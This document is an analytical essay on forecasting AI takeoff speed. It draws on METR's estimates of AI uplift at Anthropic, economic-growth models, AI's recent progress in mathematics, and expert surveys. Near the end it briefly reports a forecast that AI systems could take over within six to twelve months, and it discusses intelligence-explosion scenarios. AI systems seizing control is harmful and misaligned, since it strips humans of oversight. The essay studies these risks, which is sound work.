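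Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time on code and that AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest model, with an elasticity of 1 between code and other work, they keep dividing their time equally. Code output $M$ rises eightfold while other work stays the same, so uplift $U$ is

$$U = M^{1/2} = \sqrt{8} \approx 2.8$$

One would expect the answer to depend heavily on the elasticity, because extra code is worth little if other work is the bottleneck. But if so, researchers would have spent less time on code, and they could have produced eight times as much only if AI had made each hour of coding far more productive. That would have freed a lot of time for other work. Kwa's results show how closely the two effects cancel out:

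| Elasticity between code and other work | Required gain per hour of coding | Share of time now spent on code | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114-fold | 3.5% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.9 |

Kwa considers the 0.3 row implausible, since Anthropic's staff surely spend more than 3.5% of their time on code. An elasticity of zero is impossible in the model, because code output could then at most double. Excluding both values gives a rough lower bound of 0.5 for the elasticity between research tasks. Tadepalli's simulation allowed values from 0 to 0.83, so the bound would exclude more than half of that range.

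The calculation is less certain than the narrow range of uplifts suggests. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write more lines to do the same job. In the 2025 trial, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task. Adjusting for the middle of that range gives a real increase in code of 4.4-fold and an uplift of about 2. If half of the remaining code were also nearly worthless, the real increase would be 2.2-fold and the simple formula would give an uplift of 1.5. But AI probably helps with more than code, which would raise the uplift. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

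### Why uplift is not acceleration

An uplift of 2.5 makes AI progress less than 2.5 times as fast. Software research depends on chips for experiments as well as labor, so its pace rises by less than researchers' productivity. Software is also only one source of progress, alongside growth in training compute. The next table uses Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labor, keeps research computing on its earlier path, and assumes that software used to provide half of all progress.

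| Uplift | Pace of software progress | Pace of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (Kwa's central estimate) | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 4 (Anthropic's March poll) | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 7.4 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 12 (Anthropic's October polls) | 3.9 | 2.5 |

If AI labor alone had doubled Anthropic's overall pace, researchers would have needed an uplift of about 7. Cotra gets a range of 4 to 9 with slightly different assumptions. If research computing grew along with uplift, as Tadepalli suspects, an uplift of 3 would have been enough. That is close to what Kwa inferred from the code, so the pace could have doubled even if the October polls are wrong. Davidson and Houlden's median $p$ of 0.3 would require an uplift of 39, far more than even the staff reported. If METR is right about the pace, either $p$ is higher than 0.3 or something besides AI labor contributed a great deal.

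A constant uplift also produces only a temporary acceleration, because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner. Cotra therefore thinks the uplift needed by October was higher than at the start, perhaps 10. By Tadepalli's figures, if r is constant, permanently tripling the pace of software progress requires research labor to grow three times as fast, at 2.58 in natural logarithms per year instead of 0.86. If hiring continues at its old rate, uplift has to supply the other 1.72, which means growing 5.6-fold every year.

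Staff estimates in polls at Anthropic rose from 4 in March to 12 in October, a growth rate of 6.6-fold a year. If staff exaggerated by the same factor both times, that rate would still be right, and it would be enough to sustain the faster pace. But the March figure came from a survey of 130 researchers and the October figure from emoji votes, so the difference could easily reflect who answered and how.

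### From today's slope to full automation

METR's assessment measures how progress responds to AI labor at present levels. Takeoff speed depends on how it will respond to far more. To see how much this matters, take labor and research computing with equal weights, keep the computing fixed, and compare an elasticity of 1 with the 0.61 from *GATE*:

| Increase in research labor | Pace of software research, elasticity 1 | Pace of software research, elasticity 0.61 |
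|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 9-fold | 3 | 2.1 |
| 900-fold | 30 | 2.9 |

The models differ by about a tenth at a threefold increase, which is far too little for METR's data to detect, but by a factor of ten at the 900-fold increase in Davidson and Houlden's scenario. Better measurements of today's pace would narrow the range of starting points for a forecast of $v$ but would do little to narrow this difference.

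A doubled overall pace may be evidence about the elasticity, depending on how much research computing grew. Doubling the overall pace requires software research to go three times as fast. With an elasticity of 0.61 and fixed computing, even unlimited labor would barely achieve that, so METR's finding would count heavily against such a tight bottleneck. But if labor and research computing both tripled, research would go three times as fast at any elasticity, and the finding would be no evidence about the bottleneck. The growth in Anthropic's research computing is undisclosed, and much of what the assessment implies for takeoff depends on it.

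Full automation could also change the slope in ways that measurements of current research would not show. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life". Once it can, tasks that now wait for people will no longer delay other tasks, but the systems will lose whatever human judgment adds to them.

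### Experiments that could measure bottlenecks

Companies could learn about the bottlenecks before they automate everything, most directly by varying AI labor and computing separately. A company could randomly assign similar research projects to four groups: one with the usual number of agents and chips, one with eight times the agents, one with eight times the chips, and one with both. With equal weights, eight times the labor on fixed chips would make research 2.8 times as fast if the elasticity is 1, and 2.0 times as fast if it is 0.61. A few dozen projects would be enough to measure that difference if the outcomes have a common scale, such as the computation each project saves. No developer would have to work without AI, which avoids the problem that stopped METR's trial.

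A company could give a small project hundreds of times its usual labor, though none can yet do this for all of its research. Anthropic's weak-supervision experiment was a step toward such a project, since agents designed every experiment. Repeating it with different amounts of agent time and computing would show how quickly the returns diminish. Running such a project for months on the same chips would show whether algorithms keep improving without new hardware.

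Other experiments could test whether small training runs are a good substitute for large ones. A company could take ideas it has already tried at full size, have successive AI models predict the results from small runs alone, and compare their errors. It would be most important to find out whether newer models can predict just as accurately from smaller and smaller runs.

Some of the missing information would take almost no effort to obtain. Kwa could determine which row of his table applies from records of how Anthropic's researchers divide their time. To check whether AI writes longer code than humans for the same job, someone could remove the unnecessary lines from samples of both and compare what remains. Outsiders could test Tadepalli's explanation directly if they had annual figures for research computing, even as an index without absolute amounts.

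## Economic history and other analogues

Past climates give scientists another check on climate sensitivity. At the coldest point of the last ice age, about twenty thousand years ago, the planet was roughly 5°C colder than before industrialization. Using that cooling to infer the effect of carbon dioxide requires an estimate of what caused it. Larger ice sheets, lower greenhouse gas concentrations and some smaller changes reduced the heating of the planet by roughly 8 watts per square meter. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 4 watts, so it would warm the planet by 2.5°C if temperature responds in proportion. The estimate would be 3.3°C if the reduction was 6 watts, or 2°C if it was 10 watts.

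Analogues to AI takeoff include the several times the world economy has sped up and AI's recent progress from school contests to famous open problems in mathematics. None of these cases directly gives a value for $v$, the number of years of past progress made in the fastest year after full automation. Estimating $v$ from them requires a model, which is often less certain than the history.

### A million years of growth

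The longest record of accelerating growth is that of world population. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explained it by combining two old ideas. Technology limits how many people the land can feed, and each person has the same chance of inventing something that everyone can use. More people therefore produce more inventions, which allow more people. If $p$ is population and $k$ is a constant,

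$$\frac{\dot{p}}{p} = k\,p$$

so the growth rate rises in proportion to population itself. Kremer tested this on 37 growth rates between one million BC and 1990. Each additional billion people went with growth about 0.52 percentage points a year faster, and population accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates.

Kremer also found a natural experiment. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The larger regions started with more people, so they should have advanced faster. By 1500 their technology ranked in the same order as their land area. If population had no effect, the chance of that ranking would be 1 in 24.

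In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson used 54 estimates of world output over two million years to describe the same history as a few separate eras of steady growth. In his preferred model, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and it will double every 6.3 years once industry fully dominates. Each era grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before. If the next era brought a similar jump, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

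Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, added random shocks, such as plagues and wars, to a model of continuous acceleration. Without the shocks, the growth rate of world output $y$ is

$$\frac{\dot{y}}{y} = s\,y^{B} + \delta$$

where $s$ sets the pace and $\delta$ covers depreciation. Growth accelerates if $B$ is above zero, and Kremer's equation is the case where $B$ is 1. The technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, estimates $B$ at 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05. Ignoring depreciation, each doubling of output then makes growth about 1.5 times as fast.

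| Model | Data | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Kremer | Population, 1,000,000 BC to 1990 | Infinite population in about 2023, projecting from 1960 |
| Hanson, continuous acceleration | World output since 2,000,000 BC | Infinite output in 2004 (average error 10%) |
| Hanson, separate eras | The same | A new era with doublings every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks (average error 1.7%) |
| Roodman | World output, 10,000 BC to 2019 | Infinite output in 2047, give or take 16 years |

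The 2023 date follows from Kremer's fitted coefficient, but he expected rising incomes to slow population growth first. Roodman doesn't expect output to become infinite. He interprets the infinity as a sign that the model must fail before that point, possibly after an economic explosion driven by AI.

These results look more precise than they are. Roodman's model puts the probability that growth never explodes at about $10^{-69}$, but the calculation leaves out uncertainty about whether the equation has the right form. Hanson's range of one to two weeks for the next doubling time depends on how he joined the eras together. Another version that fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8%, gives a range from under three weeks to four years.

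### Old data and a broken loop

World population figures for dates as early as 5000 BC are estimates, and many of the early ones come from a 1978 compilation by McEvedy and Jones, who jokingly admitted to occasionally pulling numbers "out of the sky." Kremer argues that random errors would hide the pattern of larger populations growing faster, rather than create it. If one population estimate is too low, growth up to the next estimate will look too fast, so small populations will appear to grow quickly. He also found the pattern in three other data sets.

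But the three studies share much of their data. Kremer relied on McEvedy and Jones for most dates after 10,000 BC. The economist Brad De Long built his output series on Kremer's population figures, according to *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research note for the book *What We Owe the Future*. Hanson used De Long's series, and Roodman's series begins with the same four million people in 10,000 BC. If the ancient figures are wrong, all three studies could be wrong in the same direction. Kremer's comparison of separated regions avoids much of this problem, but it has only four data points.

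The acceleration also stopped. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve and jokingly predicted infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. Economic output has also fallen behind the models. Roodman compared each data point with simulations based only on earlier data, and all four points since 1990 were low relative to those simulations. His fitted curve reaches $500 trillion in 2037, which would take average growth of 11% a year from 2019. In Hanson's preferred model, industry overtakes farming as the main source of growth in 2020, when output is growing by about 5.7% a year. Actual growth averaged 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019.

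Growth economists attribute the slowdown to falling fertility. For most of history, higher output meant more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. As incomes rose further, people had fewer children, and extra output no longer produced extra inventors. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that this change accounts both for the acceleration over ten thousand years and for 150 years of steady growth in income per person in the leading economies. On this account, the slowdown is no reason to doubt the feedback loop, because it came when higher output stopped leading to more people. But extending the old curve to 2047 requires first showing that AI would let extra output produce extra ideas again.

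### Machines in place of children

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) argues that AI automation would cause explosive growth because an economy could turn its profits into more AI workers, whereas it can't turn them directly into more people. The paper defines explosive growth as world output rising more than 30% above its previous record within a year, roughly ten times the usual rate.

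One of their calculations needs no new technology. They put the cost of hardware for an AI that does an average worker's job at about $15,000, based on estimates of how much computation a human brain performs. At that price, an economy that invested 20% of its output could add AI workers fast enough to grow by 30% a year. Many Western countries have saved that share of their output in the past. The calculation assumes that AI software is as efficient as the brain and can do any worker's job.

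Another argument allows technology to improve but makes ideas harder to find. In the notation of Jones's research equation, growth accelerates if

$$r + \kappa > 1$$

where $r$ is the return to research across the economy and $\kappa$ describes the inputs that people can build, including AI workers. If doubling all those inputs doubles output, $\kappa$ is 1, and any positive $r$ is enough. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of 0.32 for $r$, so growth would accelerate even if $\kappa$ were only 0.7.

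They also examine nine objections, including regulation, shortages of land and energy, and a preference for goods made by people. They find that many are not quantified and none is decisive. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Regulation is one of the objections they take most seriously, though they think it would probably need lasting coordination among countries.

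The formula also shows why the long record has little bearing on a software intelligence explosion. Ancient economies could add farmers, fields and tools, so their growth would have accelerated whether $r$ was 0.4 or 1.4. When computing hardware is fixed, $\kappa$ drops out and software progress accelerates only if $r$ exceeds 1.

Economic history is therefore better evidence about the slower loops, in which AI improves chip technology and expands chip production. It cannot rule out any value of $v$, because a company could make ten years of AI progress in one year while world output barely changed, or output could explode in the 2040s after a decade in which $v$ never rose above 2. Economic history should mainly affect the prior, because it is hard to argue from it that growth never accelerates for long.

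### When ideas get harder to find

The estimate of 0.32 for $r$ comes from Bloom and colleagues (2020), whose work is the main historical evidence for slow change. They compared growth in American productivity between 1930 and 2015 with growth in research effort. As Roodman reports, they estimated $\beta$, the exponent for how quickly ideas get harder to find, at 3.1. Each time productivity doubles, the economy needs $2^{3.1}$, or 8.6, times as much research to keep growing at the same rate. If duplicated effort is negligible, $r$ is 1/3.1, or 0.32. Roodman adjusted research spending for consumer prices instead of skilled workers' wages and got a $\beta$ of 4.0, which lowers $r$ to 0.25.

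Unlike the long record of growth, this analogue could rule out high values of $v$ if it applied to software. The table assumes that full automation multiplies the pace of software research by 8, as in Davidson and Houlden's median case, that $p$ is 0.3, and that hardware adds half a year of progress each year. It shows how much progress would occur in the first year if $r$ stayed constant.

| Value of r | Source | Years of progress in the first year |
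|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | American economy | 1.3 |
| 0.83 | Computer chess | 3.1 |

Even with a starting speedup of 32, the highest Davidson and Houlden consider, the economy-wide return gives only 1.7 years. If research on AI software resembled research in the economy as a whole, a $v$ of 3 would be very unlikely.

Software research probably does not closely resemble the economy as a whole. The central estimates of $r$ for chess, computer vision and language models are all at least 0.83. Productivity growth also varies widely between industries. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that it has averaged 12.8% a year in the computer industry since 1987 and 1.2% in private business as a whole since 1950. A forecaster who has direct estimates for software has little reason to replace them with an average that includes farming and retail. The lower, economy-wide estimate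 of $r$ is more useful as a warning that returns could fall as a young field matures.

More recent work suggests that even constant percentage growth may be too optimistic for the economy. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find that productivity tends to rise by a similar amount each year, so its percentage growth rate falls as productivity rises. Their Bayesian analysis favored this pattern even when they gave it a low prior probability. Like Bloom and colleagues, though, they studied economies in which people did the research.

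### Weak links in past automation

Economies have also been automating work for centuries without explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti attribute this to weak links, tasks that are essential to production but that machines cannot yet do. In what they call a "heroic measurement", they divided the work of several American industries into tasks and asked ChatGPT's research tool to estimate when machines took over each one.

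By one estimate, machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most of the productivity gain came from giving machines more tasks. If private businesses had automated nothing new after 1950, while existing machines kept improving at the same rate, at least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost. That figure assumes an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. At 0.1, the loss is at least 57%.

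The same elasticity limits what AI could add. If AI did a third of the economy's work, by value, with unlimited productivity, and nothing else changed, output would rise by less than a fifth, because the other two-thirds would hold it back. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that the large gains will come only once machines do the vast majority of such tasks.

Jones and Tonetti then simulated the future with a model in which automation also helps produce new ideas. If AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry did, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite around 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

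These numbers are preliminary. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), on the blog Bayesian Investor, cites 13% growth by 2040 in the fastest scenario of what seems to be a later version, but forecasts at least 30% because automation could come much sooner. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks the two camps disagree largely because economists treat weak links as serious constraints.

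Jones and Tonetti ran their slower scenario with three assumptions about the last few percent of tasks. Growth eventually explodes if machines take over every task and falls to a low rate if 3% of tasks always need people. The paths are indistinguishable for the first 75 years, which may be the most important result for takeoff speed. It means that past automation can't show whether machines will take over the last few percent of tasks, which an explosion depends on.

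The weak links in the wider economy also differ from those in AI research. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may need people for decades include running a kindergarten class and rewiring a renovated building, and neither would delay an AI company's research. The computer industry, which they also study, is a closer match. Freezing automation in 1987 would have removed at least 20% of that industry's productivity growth, compared with at least 50% in software, retail and car manufacturing. This analogue is good evidence that the economy will respond slowly to AI at first, but much weaker evidence about $v$.

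### Mathematics in 2026

Jones illustrates weak links with an example from mathematics. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. In 2026, AI took over a much larger part of mathematical work, and researchers disagree about whether the work left to people is a weak link.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel traces AI's progress in mathematics in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). In 2023, AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024, they could barely solve any problems from a high school contest, and in 2025 they reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Early in 2026 they were solving minor open problems. In May an AI disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. By the autumn an AI had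 taken 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven chosen in 2000 as among the most important in mathematics.

Patel expects AI research to follow, and this was a large part of why he changed his forecast. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a long list of proved conjectures has limited value to them, whereas AI companies mainly want methods that work, even if no one understands why. Patel thinks this suits the current strengths of AI, which are persistence and connecting ideas from different fields. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Researchers already knew its central mechanism, attention, and an AI researcher told Patel that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

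*Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (Ord, August 2026) disputes how much of mathematics AI has automated. Ord points out that mathematicians once spent about half their working lives on calculation, and that computers took over this work without ending the profession. AI could likewise take over proof without ending it. A single line of a journal can hold more possible statements than the observable universe has particles, so even a machine that proved each one in a microsecond would need a way to find the few worth proving. Ord sees very little evidence that AI can do this or open new fields, as Descartes did when he united geometry with arithmetic. He adds that nobody has a good test for the skill, so companies also lack a good way to train it.

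Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without this skill. That reply is strong for AI research with a clear target, such as training a model with less computing, but weaker for choosing the target. Ord compares finding good questions to finding good hypotheses in science, and a company with chips for only ten of a thousand possible experiments has the same difficulty. Good judgment might matter less if experiments took little computing, because AI could then try more of them.

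The analogy with mathematics is weakest for experiments. A computer can check a formal proof with little computation, but a company may have to train a large model to find out whether a new algorithm works. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly predicts that AI will speed up mathematics and computer science more than fields that need slow or expensive experiments. AI research includes both kinds of work, so mathematics is a good analogue for writing faster code or deriving a better training method, but a poor one for research that depends on large training runs.

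Mathematics is still the closest of these analogues, since it involves the same AI systems and highly skilled intellectual work. But it shows how quickly AI can reach and pass human experts, while $v$ measures the pace of progress after AI has taken over the research. People still did much of the work of improving the models during those two years. On Anthropic's index, the period from mid-2024 to October 2026 saw about three years of progress at the earlier pace, so a $v$ of 3 would mean a comparable improvement in a single year. The record in mathematics cannot show whether that will happen, but it makes it less likely that $v$ will be low because AI stalls at the level of the best human experts, at least in work that a computer can check.

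## Expert judgment and forecasts

Patel changed his forecast because he judged that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI does best. He could not have checked this against any dataset. Forecasts of takeoff speed depend on many such judgments, and elicitation is a set of methods for turning them into probabilities. An interviewer might ask an expert for the value that $v$ has an even chance of exceeding and the value it has a one-in-ten chance of exceeding, where $v$ is the number of years of past progress made in the fastest year after full automation. An analyst then fits a curve to the answers.

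The choice of curve matters, as Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains for surveys that ask about dates. Suppose an expert answers 2 and 6. Fitting a normal distribution to $v$ gives a 0.5% chance that $v$ exceeds 10, while fitting one to the logarithm of $v$ gives 3%. The expert never chose between these curves, so a careful interviewer would also ask directly for the chance that $v$ exceeds 10.

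### Asking about speed instead of dates

In most AI surveys, respondents predict when something will happen. To learn about speed, an interviewer can ask how likely an intelligence explosion is if AI automates AI research, or how long it will take to get from one milestone to the next. The difference between a survey's median dates for two milestones can differ greatly from the gap most respondents expect. Suppose one expert expects AI to automate research in 2030 and superintelligence to arrive in 2031, a second expects 2035 and 2055, and a third expects 2045 and 2046. The median dates are 2035 and 2046, eleven years apart, but two of the three experts expect a gap of one year.

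The research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers about takeoff speed since its first survey in 2016. The median answer in 2016 was a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all tasks within two years of reaching human level. The middle half of the answers ranged from 1% to 25%.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al.) reports a much larger survey from 2023, with answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Each participant received one of three questions about an intelligence explosion. One question presented an argument describing a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and development, and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster in less than five years. More than half of those who received this question gave the argument at least about an even chance of being broadly right.

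That answer is hard to convert into $v$. The question was about technology in general, so a researcher who expected ten years of AI progress in one year, but slow progress in medicine and energy, should have called the argument unlikely. Researchers also had little AI-assisted research to observe in 2023.

Wording affects the answers too. In the same survey, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the date for full automation of labor was 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute the difference partly to economic deployment, but AI Impacts had told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the wording probably accounts for much of the 69-year gap. Sarma and colleagues add that different framings of the same definition can move estimates by ten to fifteen years.

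### A panel that answers repeatedly

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of computer scientists, economists and other specialists. The institute also surveys about 60 superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting geopolitical events) and 1,400 members of the public. By repeating the surveys, the institute can see how opinions change and check the forecasts against events.

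The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey from November and December 2025, designed around the possibility that AI-driven research would cause an explosion of capabilities. The questions covered programming tests, hiring, company valuations and data centers, which are at best indirect evidence about the speed of takeoff. For example, the median expert expected the leading AI companies to be worth $20 million per employee by the end of 2030, up from $14.2 million, but investors could pay that much before either a fast or a slow takeoff.

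In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters when most of its panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100. If it did occur by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

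The same experts expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030. The twenty years between that and AGI don't necessarily mean they expect a slow takeoff, because subtracting medians can mislead and the AGI question covers every office job, not just AI research. An expert could expect AI to automate AI research in 2035, make ten years of progress in the next year, and still take until 2050 to master the last few occupations.

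The AGI question also asks panelists to predict one another's opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* mistakenly presented the 23% answer to an earlier question of this kind as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. The figure was a forecast of the share of panelists who would say that rapid progress had happened, and the institute corrected the error. A panelist who was certain that progress would be moderate could still have answered 23% if they expected some colleagues to judge it rapid.

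### What researchers expect from automated research

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, although 16 of the interviews included technical reasons to doubt explosive growth.

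Computing power was the limit participants raised most often, in 11 interviews. Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the main difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce many ideas. This is similar to Ord's point about mathematics, and the difficulty would slow research directly if each bad idea takes an experiment to rule out.

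We cannot infer from this sample how common these opinions are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and many of those who agreed to take part had published on self-improving AI or attended workshops on related subjects. Their definition of an intelligence explosion also conflated accelerating improvement with exponential growth. It described each generation of AI improving the next one faster than before, "resulting in exponential growth" in capabilities. But exponential growth means a constant growth rate, and algorithmic efficiency already grows roughly exponentially. A participant could therefore have accepted an explosion while expecting a $v$ only slightly above 1.

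### Forecasts against eighteen months of progress

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with events over the previous eighteen months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. The table combines some of his comparisons with the institute's own results.

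| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a hard programming test | Experts: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Longest tasks AI completes with 80% success | Experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
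| AI solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Over 1,000 researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Some of these results are less impressive than they look. The programming score of 33% came from solving five problems out of 15. But the experts' forecast for task length was low even compared with existing trends. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Their forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of the year implied a doubling every 216 days, whereas METR's 50% time horizon had been doubling every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, the record would have reached 5.8 hours by the end of the year. Todd, who is on the panel, forecast six hours.

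Todd blames two mistakes for his low forecasts. He didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also failed to appreciate that, when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% on a test is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

This record is not a good reason to raise every forecast of $v$. The unit of $v$ is already the faster pace of 2024 and 2025, so someone who underestimated that pace would have dated milestones too late without necessarily underestimating how much automation would speed things up. Most of the outcomes also come from the same period of unusually rapid progress, and two of the five concern mathematics, so they are not five separate tests of skill. The forecasters were also right that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

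Company leaders' better record could reflect private knowledge or a habit of predicting rapid progress that happened to be right this time. Todd's rule of thumb is that what leaders expected within six months took six to eighteen months. If their forecasts of takeoff were similarly optimistic, a prediction of ten years of progress in one year would correspond to a $v$ of roughly three to ten.

### Forecasts in November 2026

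Informed people still disagree widely. Patel now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. He also expects automated research to compress a great deal of progress into a single year. Paul Christiano, who expected a slow takeoff in 2018, has moved further. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he now thinks that very rapid progress is close, that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and that companies should pause until safety work catches up.

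Ege Erdil is more doubtful, although he has argued that full automation would cause explosive economic growth. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) puts Erdil's probability of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. His opponent in the debate, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, gives the explosion more than 50%. Their odds differ by a factor of at least four, so evidence favoring an early explosion by 4 to 1 would bring Erdil to even odds. Both thought the difference was too small to change the need for a plan.

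Erdil's 20% doesn't determine what he thinks about speed. He could think AI has a 25% chance of automating research early enough and, if it does, an 80% chance of causing an explosion in time. Or he could give early automation a 60% chance and a subsequent explosion a one-in-three chance. Both pairs multiply to 20%, but they imply very different expectations for $v$. Anyone using his forecast would need to ask him how likely he thinks an explosion is if research is automated early enough.

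The November forecasts also moved together. On 5 November, METR released its estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled, and Mowshowitz describes Patel, Christiano and the AI Futures Project presenting shorter forecasts within two weeks. By 19 November, Croxton (2026) was reporting in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027. By contrast, the institute's panel had barely changed its opinion of AI's long-term importance between mid-2025 and spring 2026. Its average forecast for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-level scale of technological importance.

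Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the November changes but thinks people should have made many of them months earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal progress, so METR's result should not have been a great surprise. Bayes' rule supports part of this criticism. Suppose a forecaster thought METR had an 80% chance of finding a doubling if takeoff were going to be fast and a 60% chance if it were going to be slow. The finding would raise a 50% probability of fast takeoff only to 57%. Someone who had suspected the companies of exaggerating could reasonably make a larger change, because METR had seen internal data. Even then, three people's responses to one report are not three new pieces of evidence.

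### Private knowledge and shared reading

One reason to take expert opinion seriously, according to Williams (2026) in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, is that many people who expect AI to improve itself rapidly are well informed, and some have excellent forecasting records. Insiders can also use unreleased models, see which experiments failed, and find out how much computing goes to research. Public data don't include this information, so an insider's forecast could contain evidence about takeoff speed.

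An expert's opinion adds nothing if it is formed only from evidence already in the calculation. An interviewer could try to isolate the expert's private evidence by asking for two probabilities, one based on everything the expert knows and one based only on public evidence. An insider who answers 60% and 50% is reporting private evidence that favors the hypothesis by 1.5 to 1, which is much weaker than a bare forecast of 60% might suggest. The separation would be rough, since people find it hard to ignore what they know.

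There is plenty of evidence that these experts read the same sources. One of the company researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed estimated when AI would be able to do 40-hour tasks by counting doublings of METR's time horizon. Patel's essay relies on METR's assessment, Anthropic's figures on automation and OpenAI's data on its staff's use of coding agents, and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project helped with the research. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, who build models of takeoff, wrote GovAI's white paper with Jakub Pachocki and Jack Clark, who hold senior positions at OpenAI and Anthropic, among others. Treating Davidson's model, Pachocki's opinion and METR's data as separate lines of evidence would probably count the same observations more than once.

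Opinion also depends on where people work. Interviewees told Field and colleagues that people who strongly believe in rapid progress are more likely to leave universities for AI companies. Skeptics pointed out that companies have a financial reason to impress investors. One academic described a different pressure, saying that raising the possibility of an intelligence explosion could get a researcher "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The divide may be narrowing. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic who attended an AI safety meeting in October, reports that AI researchers now struggle to name concrete tasks they are sure AI won't do soon.

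Insiders with private knowledge can still be surprised by AI progress. Stephanie Chan, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by employees of AI companies, wrote that progress had surprised her every few months, no matter how often she updated her predictions.

Much of the disagreement would remain even if everyone had the same information. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used AI models to extract the arguments about AI risk from interviews on a popular podcast. On extinction risk, optimists and pessimists disagreed about what would happen and what would cause it, including how fast capabilities would arrive, but rarely about current facts. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that technologists and economists stayed far apart even when they had incentives to find common ground, and suggests that they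 start from different priors. Averaging the two groups' forecasts would hide that difference, and the average would depend mostly on how many people from each group answered.

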